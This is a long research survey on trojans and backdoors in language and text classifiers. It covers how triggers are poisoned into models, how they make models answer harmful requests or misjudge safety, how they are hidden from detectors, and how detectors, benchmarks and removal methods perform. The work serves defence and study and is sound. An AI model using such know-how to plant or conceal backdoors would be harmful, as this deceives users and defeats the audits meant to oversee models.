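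In their comparison, ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate to between 1% and 3% for one Gemma and two Qwen models, but left it above 50% for two Llama models. The 2024 study found that trojans can survive safety training, but these results show that whether they do depends a good deal on the model. It may also depend on the trojan's behaviour, since training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a trojan that makes it comply.

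The third method, *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026), teaches the suspect model some unrelated science questions and then makes it unlearn them. The unlearning step pushes the model's internal representation of those questions in the opposite direction while training continues on ordinary questions. This also removes the trojan, and the defender does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, although the separate detection step does need a clean model for comparison. The paper does not report results for training on the ordinary questions alone, so it is unclear how much the unlearning contributes.

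The table gives results for all three methods, though each study measured ordinary performance differently. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that another language model scores out of ten. For perplexity, lower is better.

| Method and model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy trojan, Llama-3.1-8B, random-string trigger | 83.8% | 1.0% | MT-Bench 5.30 → 5.44 |
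| Dummy trojan, Llama-3.1-8B, writing-style trigger | 92.9% | 7.1% | MT-Bench 5.21 → 5.42 |
| Dummy trojan, Mistral-7B, random-string trigger | 77.8% | 0% | MT-Bench 4.63 → 4.04 |
| Neuron pruning, average of five models | 65.2% | 2.5% | About 97% kept |
| Unlearning, Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 1.0% | Perplexity 5.73 → 6.39 |
| Unlearning, Llama 3 | 93.3% | 0.8% | Perplexity 5.83 → 7.28 |

The loss of ordinary performance varies between models. Iwahana and colleagues do not consider it substantial, but Mistral's score fell by 10% to 13% across the three trigger types when they repaired a finished model. Unlearning raised the perplexity of simple stories by about 11% for two models and 25% for the third. Pruning was less thorough on a larger model, Llama-2-70b-chat, where it reduced average attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%.

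TrojAI's organisers combined the benefit and the cost in a single measure, which Reese and colleagues call fidelity. For a trojaned model it is

$$
\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}}}
$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $U$ is a score for ordinary performance. For language models, TrojAI took $U$ from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With MT-Bench scores in its place, the repaired Mistral model in the table would have a fidelity of 0.87, although its trojan never worked in the final test.

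Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that complete removal was still unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. The later results are impressive but do not overturn this conclusion. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests in each test of their main experiment, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. They also did not test their method against a trojan designed to resist it.

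These researchers could also measure what remained because they had chosen the triggers themselves. A defender who has recovered a trigger with Microsoft's scanner can run the same check after a repair, but only for that trigger. In a related experiment, Iwahana and colleagues suppressed three unknown trojans at once, reducing each one's success rate to about 4% or less. But all three had the same purpose, so a second trojan with a different purpose could survive the repair and go unnoticed in the check.

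## Testing detectors on hidden collections of text models: T-Miner and TrojAI (2020 to 2026)

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner mostly on models they had trojaned themselves. A more realistic test uses hundreds of models, some clean and some trojaned, which the detector's designers have never seen. The TrojAI programme began running such tests in 2020 and extended them to text in March 2021. T-Miner, an early detector for text classifiers, also came out in 2021. Its designers tested it on a large collection of models that they had built themselves.

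### How T-Miner looks for a trigger

Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, train a text generator to find words that flip a suspect classifier's answers. The method needs the classifier and its vocabulary but no real texts. It works as follows:

1. Make nonsense texts by stringing together 15 random words from the vocabulary, and let the suspect classifier label 5,000 of them.
2. Train the generator to rewrite these texts so that the classifier's answer changes, for instance from "negative" to "positive", while most of the words stay the same.
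3. Collect the words that the generator adds, and keep the combinations that flip at least 60% of a separate set of nonsense texts.
4. Compare these combinations with 1,000 random phrases that have the same label, using the classifier's last hidden layer. If any combination lies far from all the clusters that the others form, report a trojan.

In step 2, the generator minimises a sum of three losses:

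$$
L_G = L_R + 0.5\,L_C + 0.03\,L_{\text{div}}
$$

$L_R$ is high when the new text departs from the original, and $L_C$ is high when the classifier doesn't give the desired answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ is high when the generator changes different texts in different ways. Without this term, the generator could flip each text with a different change instead of finding a single change that flips nearly all of them, as a trigger does. When Azizi and colleagues removed the term, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 trojaned models.

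T-Miner includes step 4 because untampered classifiers also have weaknesses that change the predicted class of many texts at once. Azizi and colleagues expected a planted trigger to produce an unusual pattern inside the network, and a natural weakness to produce a pattern more like that of ordinary text from the target class.

### T-Miner's results on LSTMs and transformers

The tests covered 1,100 classifiers. Those for restaurant reviews, film reviews and hate speech were LSTMs, those for news topics were bidirectional LSTMs, and those for fake news were small transformers. In the main test, the triggers were one to four words long and worked at least 97% of the time on average for every task. The other tests made detection harder.

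| Test | Trojaned models missed | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, five tasks | 0 of 240 | 3 of 240 |
| Trigger words scattered through the text | 0 of 50 | – |
| Ten triggers in each model | 0 of 50 | – |
| Trojan trained not to stand out in the last layer | 0 of 30 | – |
| Trigger that affects only one of three classes | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Trigger made of very common words | 25 of 150 | – |
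| Weak trojan, under 60% attack success | 16 of 150 | – |
| Spam filters | 0 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

Azizi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 98.75%, but this matches the result for the clean models alone in the main test (237 of 240). Including the trojaned models would raise it to 99.4%. The false alarm rate was 1.25% in the main test but 40% for the spam filters, which earlier research had found to be easily disrupted by random changes to a message.

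T-Miner recovered all the words in only 2 of the 60 three-word triggers and in none of the 60 four-word triggers. It still detected the trojans, because one trigger word combined with a few other helpful words was often enough. For a restaurant-review classifier with the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only the trigger word "stuffed", but the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful" changed the classification of 98% of the nonsense texts.

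The result for common words is weaker than it looks in the table. In 63 of the 125 models that T-Miner caught, it found none of the trigger words and flagged some other weakness. Clean models seldom had a weakness that stood out in this way, so the trojan may have caused it indirectly. Even so, T-Miner would have given the wrong words to a user who wanted to block the trigger.

Azizi and colleagues chose the triggers, trained the models and set the 60% threshold. They also tried to defeat their own detector, which many designers don't do, but an outside attacker might use a method they hadn't considered.

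### How TrojAI kept its models hidden

In TrojAI, one group built the models and others built the detectors. NIST, which ran the tests, divided each round's models into as many as three sets. It published the training set, with labels showing which models had trojans, so teams could develop detectors. It kept the test set on its own server, where it ran the teams' programs without an internet connection. Because a team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, it might gradually tune its detector to the test set. NIST also kept a holdout set to check for this.

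The TrojAI programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. Nearly 6,900 were text models from six rounds between 2021 and 2023, and fewer than 200 were large language models.

A detector had to give each model a probability of being trojaned. At first, the main score was cross-entropy, where lower is better:

$$
\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]
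$$

Here $p_i$ is the detector's probability that model $i$ is trojaned, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.693. The target in the earlier rounds was 0.345, about half of that.

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99% probability of being trojaned produces a loss of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 90%, although most users would draw the same conclusion from both. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0% and 100%. The programme eventually made AUC its main score. Here, AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher probability than a random clean one.

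### Scores in the text rounds

The table shows results for two teams, one led from Purdue University and the other at Indiana University. Both used trigger inversion, which starts from a model and searches for an input that sets off its trojan. Each score gives the AUC and then the cross-entropy.

| Round and task | Training models | Test models | Purdue | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021, sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 |
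| April 2021, sentiment | 48 | 480 | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| May 2021, finding names | 192 | 384 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 |
| September 2021, answering questions | 120 | 360 | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 |
| January 2022, all three tasks | 210 | 420 | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| April 2024, large language models | 12 | 12 | 1.00 / 0.32 | – |

AUC and cross-entropy can give very different pictures of the same detector. In April 2021, Indiana's detector ranked 79% of pairs of clean and trojaned models correctly, but its cross-entropy was worse than if it had answered 50% every time. An AUC of 0.92 is good, but a random clean model would still look more suspicious than a random trojaned one 8% of the time.

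The 504 test models of March 2021 were trained on film and product reviews, and half had trojans. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 47 corrupted models in this set and attributes them to a packaging error that gave triggers to models labelled clean. NIST advises researchers to use the similar April set instead. If all 47 were among the 252 supposedly clean models, a perfect detector scored against the wrong labels would have an AUC of only about 0.91. Both teams scored higher, so the error probably affected the published copy and not the models on NIST's server.

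The January 2022 round was the most varied test of text classifiers. According to NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, the models were versions of three pretrained transformers, and each model judged film reviews, labelled names in news text, or found the answer to a question in a passage. A trigger was a word such as "standard" or a phrase such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany".

The triggers worked in 17 different ways. Some worked only in one part of the text, such as the first half. In question answering, some made the model report that the passage contained no answer, and others made it give the trigger itself as the answer. NIST also trained some models on decoy triggers that had no effect, so a detector could not rely on signs that a model had seen an odd phrase many times. Detectors had 15 minutes of computing time per model.

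### Trigger inversion in text classifiers

T-Miner's generator is one way to do trigger inversion. The Purdue team's methods search more directly, using gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the model's answer. With text, the difficulty is that no small change leads from "cat" to "dog". A method called DBS gets around this by letting a trigger position hold a blend of every token in the vocabulary:

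$$
e = \sum_{i} w_i\, e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}
$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and the search adjusts the numbers $z_i$ until the blend $e$ makes the model misclassify a set of sample texts. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ shifts weight to the token with the largest $z_i$. For two tokens with $z$ values of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.1.

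A blend of many tokens is easy to adjust but may not correspond to any real word. Lowering the temperature brings the blend close to a single word, but if the temperature is low from the start, the search tends to get stuck on a word that doesn't work well. DBS therefore starts with a higher temperature and gradually lowers it. Its designers tested it on 1,584 transformer models from TrojAI and 120 models with stealthier trojans, and it detected more trojans than the four alternatives.

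PICCOLO, an earlier method from the same team, also searches over blends but does not have to recover the exact trigger. It lists likely trigger words, then tests whether any of them has an unusually strong effect on the classifier's decision. This helps with long triggers, where the search might find only one or two of the words. On 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, its AUC was around 0.9, and it won the April and May 2021 rounds.

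Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. It can also show a user the suspected trigger. Its main weaknesses are that it takes a lot of computation and assumes a small, consistent trigger, so it can work poorly when a model has several triggers for the same answer.

### Weight analysis

Detectors can instead examine a model's weights without running it on any text. A detector computes statistics of each layer's weights, such as their average, spread and largest values, and a separate classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate a trojan. In an August 2023 round on question answering, a team from the International Computer Science Institute achieved an AUC of 0.95 and a cross-entropy of 0.09. Once trained, the classifier is fast. The team's program took about 50 minutes for the whole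 set of models, while trigger inversion can take several minutes per model.

Another team used the weights themselves in place of summary statistics. Write $\theta$ for a selection of up to 1,000 weights from a model. The detector's probability that the model is trojaned is:

$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \theta + b)}}
$$

where the detector learns $w$ and $b$ from models whose status it knows. For the same question-answering round, this simple formula had an AUC of 0.97.

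That result depended on subtracting a reference model's weights from each model's weights. All the models in the round came from a few public pretrained transformers, so the subtraction left mainly the changes made by later training. Without it, the AUC was 0.90.

Sorting the weights within each layer by size lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. Sorting helps with models trained from scratch, where the same feature may end up in a different place each time, but fine-tuned models mostly keep their original arrangement, so sorting discards useful information.

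Weight analysis therefore suits small models with a known common ancestor, provided the defender has plenty of labelled examples. It did less well in the mixed round of January 2022, where SRI International's weight-histogram detector had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for SRI's trigger inversion and 0.92 for Purdue's.

Large language models are even harder to check, because the changes that make up a trojan can be tiny compared with the rest of the weights. The April 2024 round also provided only 12 labelled models, far too few to learn a reliable pattern from. Even when weight analysis works, it gives only a probability that a model has a trojan, and a user who wants proof would still need to find the trigger. It might be sensible to screen many models by their weights and then run trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

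### The mercury laboratory thermometer

The language models of April 2024 were surprisingly easy to catch because they had memorized their triggers. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and when a tester gave the model the word "mercury", it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". The phrase was rare in the model's original training data, but the model had seen it many times while learning the trojan. The hidden outputs were also fixed pieces of text, and the models often completed them in the same way.

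SRI International used this habit in a detector that looks for suspiciously well-memorised sequences. It splits a sequence into a beginning $x$ and an ending $y$ and calculates a memorisation score:

$$
\text{MS}(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}
$$

The fraction measures how much more likely the ending becomes after that beginning. For example, suppose "laboratory thermometer" normally has a probability of one in a million. If an untampered model gives it 0.1% after "mercury", the fraction is 1,000. If a trojaned model gives it 95%, the fraction is 950,000.

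This detector had an AUC of 1.00, as did Purdue's BAIT, which looks for memorised outputs. Luck is unlikely to explain these scores, because if 6 of the 12 test models had trojans, random guesses would rank every trojaned model above every clean one only once in 924 attempts. But the scores apply to trojans that repeated fixed phrases, and 12 models can't represent the range of trojans that an attacker might plant. Purdue's cross-entropy of 0.32 shows that its probabilities were far from certain, even though its ranking was perfect.

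The organisers then made the hidden behaviour less repetitive. They used a Llama model to write answers that differed in meaning from the normal ones but followed no fixed wording. In one version, a trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advert for a fictional product on a related subject. The model made up new adverts, so a detector had no single output to recover. But the triggers were still fixed words or phrases, and a detector might find one if the model had memorised it.

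Reese and colleagues describe trojan detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, because these models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to search. The April 2024 scores are weak evidence against this view, because the triggers in those models were easy to discover.

### Common phrases and weak trojans

TrojAI's organisers chose their first text triggers by hand and noticed a trade-off. Random words made more specific triggers but were more likely to attract attention. Common phrases were easy to overlook, but people also used them innocently and set off the trojan.

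Common wording also seems to make a trojan harder to plant and to detect. Clean examples that contain the same words weaken the association between trigger and target label. When Azizi and colleagues built triggers from very frequent words, they had to poison 25% of the examples instead of 10%, and single common words never worked reliably. T-Miner also missed these triggers more often than any others except the weak ones in hate-speech classifiers.

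In the January 2022 round, NIST's analysts found that the stronger detectors gave the right verdict on trojaned models about 82% of the time overall, but only 66% of the time on sentiment classifiers with a phrase as the trigger. Phrase triggers in the name-finding models were also harder than average to detect.

Detectors were also more accurate on models with stronger trojans. The analysts measured a trojan's strength by the model's F1 score on triggered texts, counting the attacker's answer as correct. Detectors were right 90% of the time when this score was at least 98.8%, and 72% of the time when it was lower. Even the trojans with lower scores were fairly strong, because NIST had required a score above 90% for sentiment models and above 95% for the others. The task may also explain part of the difference. Some sentiment triggers were hard to train into the models, so sentiment models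 are probably over-represented among the lower scores.

Azizi and colleagues tested much weaker trojans by poisoning only 1% of the training examples, which brought the attack success rate below 60%. T-Miner still caught 134 of the 150 trojaned classifiers, because it could combine a trigger word with other words that pushed the classifier toward the same output. All 16 misses were among the 30 hate-speech classifiers. Detectors need to catch weak trojans too, because an attacker who can try many times might accept a success rate of 50%.

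### Detectors that fit one round too closely

A detector can learn quirks of its training models instead of general signs of a trojan. TrojAI's analysts checked for this in image classifiers by comparing detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training set but badly on the other two, and later versions narrowed the gap. Scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the hidden test models through repeated submissions. But detectors built for one image round often did poorly on another.

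The text rounds give indirect evidence of the same problem. The tasks in March and April 2021 were very similar, but the training set shrank from 1,656 models to 48. Indiana's AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.79, while Purdue's stayed at 0.94. Indiana's method may have relied more on labelled examples, although the two rounds could have differed in other ways.

The TrojAI organisers made training sets smaller to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a few examples. In some later rounds they released only one clean model and one trojaned model. This is closer to what a real user faces, since a user is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled copies of the model.

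### Natural trojans in text

T-Miner raised three false alarms in the main test, all on classifiers of restaurant reviews. The suspicious phrases included "delicious wonderful perfect". "Delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive training reviews, so the classifiers had learned to associate it strongly with positive reviews. Such words are an example of a natural trojan, because adding a few of them to a complaint could flip the classifier's answer much as a planted trigger would.

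Azizi and colleagues regard these words as triggers inherent in the data. They also describe T-Miner's 16 false alarms on spam filters as an unexpected benefit, because the detector had found models that were easy to fool. That view is reasonable for someone who wants a robust filter, but less helpful for someone checking whether a supplier has tampered with a model.

Reese and colleagues similarly conclude from TrojAI as a whole that attackers can potentially exploit natural trojans just like planted ones, and that the same detection methods can help developers find and fix ordinary flaws. In the competition, though, detecting a natural trojan in a clean model counted as a false alarm, so teams had to design filters to remove such cases.

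Trying the suspicious phrase on other models might help distinguish a planted trigger from a natural weakness. Reese and colleagues point out that planted triggers differ from model to model, whereas unrelated chatbots are often vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. "Delicious wonderful perfect" would probably sway most classifiers trained on restaurant reviews, but "white stuffed meatballs" should affect only a poisoned one. This check would fail if the other models had learned from the same poisoned data.

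## Searching about 800 trojaned language models for their triggers (2026)

T-Miner and several TrojAI detectors could detect that a model had a trojan without finding its exact trigger. *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 trojaned models that Hughes, Xing and colleagues released in July 2026, tests whether a defender can recover the trigger itself. Its models are built from six open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The team found that a planted trigger is often recognizable once a defender tries it, but searches guided by a model's gradients find other strings instead.

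### What the defender knows

The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. They have no training data or clean reference model, and do not know whether the model has a trojan.

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the defender knows the trojan's behaviour. Language models contain many harmless conditional rules, such as replying in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and a detector without a definition of malicious behaviour would flag these too. A well-made trojan also leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so the defender needs some idea of what to look for.

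Defenders had more help in earlier benchmarks. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Competitors received the exact text of every output and the triggers for 20 of the outputs.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with five trojaned versions of Llama 2, each with its own trigger. The two best teams compared the models' embedding tables to find tokens that had changed unusually in one of them. For four of the models, one team narrowed the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. The other recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several related models to compare.

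TrojAI's teams had labelled models to learn from and could compare its language models with the public originals. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made detection significantly easier.

### Triggers, behaviours and controls

The simplest trigger in *ToxScreen* is the token "pls", placed before, after or inside the prompt. Another is a phrase giving the year as 2027, which the model must distinguish from the same phrase with 2026. Other triggers are related names, such as "POTUS Joe" and "President Biden", and the team tests this trojan with "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data. The trigger can also be a style (Gen-Z slang) or a topic (Elon Musk). With the topic trigger, the prompt contains no added marker.

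The trojans produce four behaviours: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, giving very negative answers, and being negative about a particular person. The poisoning rate is 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For every configuration, the team trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

The table shows the strongest trojan for each behaviour and model. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then how often the same trojaned model showed the behaviour without the trigger.

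| Behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Labels harmful prompts safe | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
| Very negative answers | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
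| Negative about one person | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The team describes the trojans as high-quality, but in 6 of the 24 cells even the strongest trojan worked less than half the time. Some of the roughly 800 models therefore contain little for a defender to find.

### Ranking 24,000 candidates

The most successful method was a simple look-up. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared.

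They did this for 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of them and in the top three in 17. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, a trigger for answering harmful requests ranked first with a success rate of 97%.

*ToxScreen* concludes that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the trojan is effective, which is true only if "effective" means that the trigger works clearly better than random tokens. OLMo's strongest trojan for labelling harmful prompts as safe worked 100% of the time, but the planted trigger ranked 23rd in the look-up for that behaviour. In the corresponding Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label, so its rank was uninformative. Qwen's trigger for answering harmful requests ranked 345th, though that trojan was weak.

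The training data may explain why so many random tokens worked. The clean counterparts of the examples containing "pls" had no other word in its place, so training did not teach the model to ignore other added words. TrojanLM had the same problem until its designers added training examples with only part of the trigger.

### The cost of an open search

The planted trigger was always in the pool, so the experiment measures how well the look-up ranks a trigger, not whether a defender would have thought to try it. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. It would never include a phrase of several tokens, such as the one about the year.

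The team also inserted candidates at the position where the model was trained to respond to the trigger, which a real defender would not know. Knowing the position may matter less, because Li and colleagues found that moving the trigger to the start, middle or end of the prompt barely changed its success rate in two trojaned models with about seven billion parameters.

Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model. The table compares this with an exhaustive search of a 32,000-token vocabulary like Llama 2's, assuming 1,000 runs per second.

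| Candidates | Number | Runs on 150 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToxScreen*'s pool | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| Every single token | 32,000 | 4.8 million | 80 minutes |
| Every pair of tokens | 1.02 billion | 154 billion | 4.9 years |
| Every sequence of three | 32.8 trillion | 4.9 quadrillion | 156,000 years |

An exhaustive search is therefore practical for single-token triggers but for almost nothing longer. Llama 3's vocabulary would give 16 billion pairs of tokens to test. Searching memorised text, as Microsoft's scanner does, avoids most of this computation if the model has memorised its trigger. Fragments of longer triggers sometimes work, so testing each token on its own might still expose some of those triggers. But it wouldn't find a trigger that is a writing style, and a defender would find the Elon Musk trojan only by thinking to test prompts about him.

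Ranking can also fail when the trigger is on the list. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a sentiment classifier with the trigger "Tell me seriously". When the researchers ranked three-token candidates by how strongly they favoured the label "positive", the true trigger came 1,892nd. Words such as "beautifully" and "proficient" dominated the top of the ranking because they push any sentiment classifier towards "positive".

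### Gradient search finds other strings

A defender can use a gradient search, as the Purdue team did in TrojAI, instead of trying every candidate. In *ToxScreen*, this kind of search never recovered the planted trigger, but it found other inputs that broke the model's safeguards. This makes sense because the search's objective doesn't favour the attacker's trigger over any other string that produces the same behaviour.

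The 2023 competition had already produced strong evidence of this. The winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the target output, but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, on a measure based on shared sequences of words. According to Maloyan and colleagues, randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would score between 0.14 and 0.17 for similarity. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports on the competition and questions whether such methods are suitable for auditing models.

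Maloyan and colleagues also found that the planted triggers often had better strings among their close neighbours, so a search that started at the true trigger would have moved away from it. In the 2024 contest, one string found using gradients produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, despite sharing no tokens with it.

Trigger inversion did well in TrojAI's text rounds partly because scores depended on judging whether a model was trojaned, not on finding the exact trigger. With a chat model, finding a string that works as a trigger does not show whether anyone planted a trojan, and the same is true of the gibberish strings that DeCNIP finds.

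### Curvature analysis

Many strings produced the unwanted behaviour, so the team looked for a difference in how planted triggers affect the model's use of its weights. They drew on an idea from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). Changing weights that matter for ordinary performance would noticeably damage the model, so a stealthy trojan should depend mainly on weights that can change without such damage.

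Keenan and colleagues test this by making many small random changes to a model's weights. If the loss on a suspicious input does not rise and fall with the loss on trusted examples, the model is probably processing that input unusually. The method achieved an AUC of at least 0.98 on trojaned language models. However, it needs trusted examples, and it flags suspicious inputs but does not search for an unknown trigger.

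*ToxScreen* applies a related measure to candidate triggers. For a model with weights $\theta$ and input $x$, let $B(\theta, x)$ be how strongly the model's internal activity points in the direction associated with refusing a request. The team calculates:

$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

The matrix $M$ describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures its overall strength. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares a prompt containing candidate $c$ with the same prompt without it. A low ratio suggests that the candidate has disconnected refusal from the weights that normally control it.

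A toy model with one weight $\theta$ and one input number $x$ shows the idea, though real networks are much less tidy. Let $B = \theta x (1-s)$, where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The second derivative with respect to $\theta$ and $x$ is $1-s$, so the trigger reduces it from 1 to 0 and $\rho$ is 0. An ordinary jailbreak might lower $x$, which weakens refusal but leaves the derivative at 1, so $\rho$ is 1.

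Among candidates that worked at least 30% of the time, most unplanted strings had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers had a ratio below it. In a Llama model with the Biden trojan, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22 and success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

The evidence for a reliable threshold is weaker. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, and its plots average the triggers over several behaviours, which could hide individual failures. In their online summary, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan using curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time and gradient search 0%. The scan had an easier task, because it chose from a list of candidates while gradient search had to construct a string.

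A simpler check of the refusal direction did not help. In four of the six models, the direction's strength in each layer was almost the same with and without a trojan.

As in TrojAI's weight analysis, a clean reference makes the weights much more informative. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw scores say little about trojans, since the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises the score $s_v$ of each token $v$:

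$$
z_v = \frac{s_v - m_v}{d_v}
$$

where $m_v$ and $d_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across several clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest of 49,152 scores belonged to "ledger". The method put one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary trojans in two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to defeat it without weakening the trojan, and the defender in *ToxScreen* has no trusted base model to subtract.

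### Side effects as warning signs

Some trojans changed the models in ways that a defender might notice without finding a trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below the clean controls to about 10 points above them. Trojans that suppressed refusals tended to lower accuracy, and those that made answers more negative tended to raise it. Average scores on three other tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the controls.

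*ToxScreen* suggests monitoring such scores as a defence, but the benchmark's defender has no matched clean model and so cannot measure the change. Published scores for the original model might be a rough substitute, though ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's accuracy, and the paper gives no false alarm rate.

General vulnerability is easier to check. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer harmful requests, the median random token got past its safeguards 53% of the time. A defender could discover this without a reference model or the trigger, and would have good reason to reject the model. This result would not prove sabotage, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. A model that resists random tokens could still contain a trojan, since several of the trojans that made answers negative worked well with the trigger and almost never without it.

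These side effects may also be less common in trojans from a careful attacker. Hughes and colleagues call their own training methods naive and doubt that anyone would deploy many of the resulting models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports that training a trojan more intensely than usual made it harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons on small text classifiers, and so did training it less intensely. *ToxScreen* varies the poisoning rate partly for this reason, but it does not break down its look-up results by rate.

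The team also tried to hide trojans by training models to match the original model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Trojans meant to make a model give negative answers still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding the Llama 8B models, which the training badly damaged. Trojans meant to make a model answer harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% for similar models without the concealment.

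## How text trojans differ from image trojans

Gradient search never recovered a planted trigger in *ToxScreen*, but it had worked well on image classifiers. Researchers developed the first trojans and many of the defences against them for those classifiers. Some of those ideas work on text with little change, while others depend on properties that only images have.

### Marked digits and stop signs

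In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits but give a wrong answer whenever a single pixel in the bottom right corner was bright. They had checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so the trigger could not appear by accident. A rare string such as "cf" has the same advantage in text.

The experiment covered all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of marked images, and the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the network was trained to read each marked digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4, and it did so more than 99% of the time.

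The second task was to find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

| Network | Marked stop signs read as speed limits | Accuracy on ordinary signs |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | – | 90.0% |
| Trojaned, yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Trojaned, picture of a bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
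| Trojaned, picture of a flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The bomb trojan lowered ordinary accuracy by almost three percentage points, mainly because the network recognised only 76.3% of speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the untampered network.

Gu and colleagues also tested an untampered network on signs marked with the trigger, a yellow square sticker. Many text studies lack this control. The network they had trained to give marked signs a random wrong label classified only 1.3% of them correctly. The untampered network scored 82.0% on marked signs, so the sticker alone caused only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

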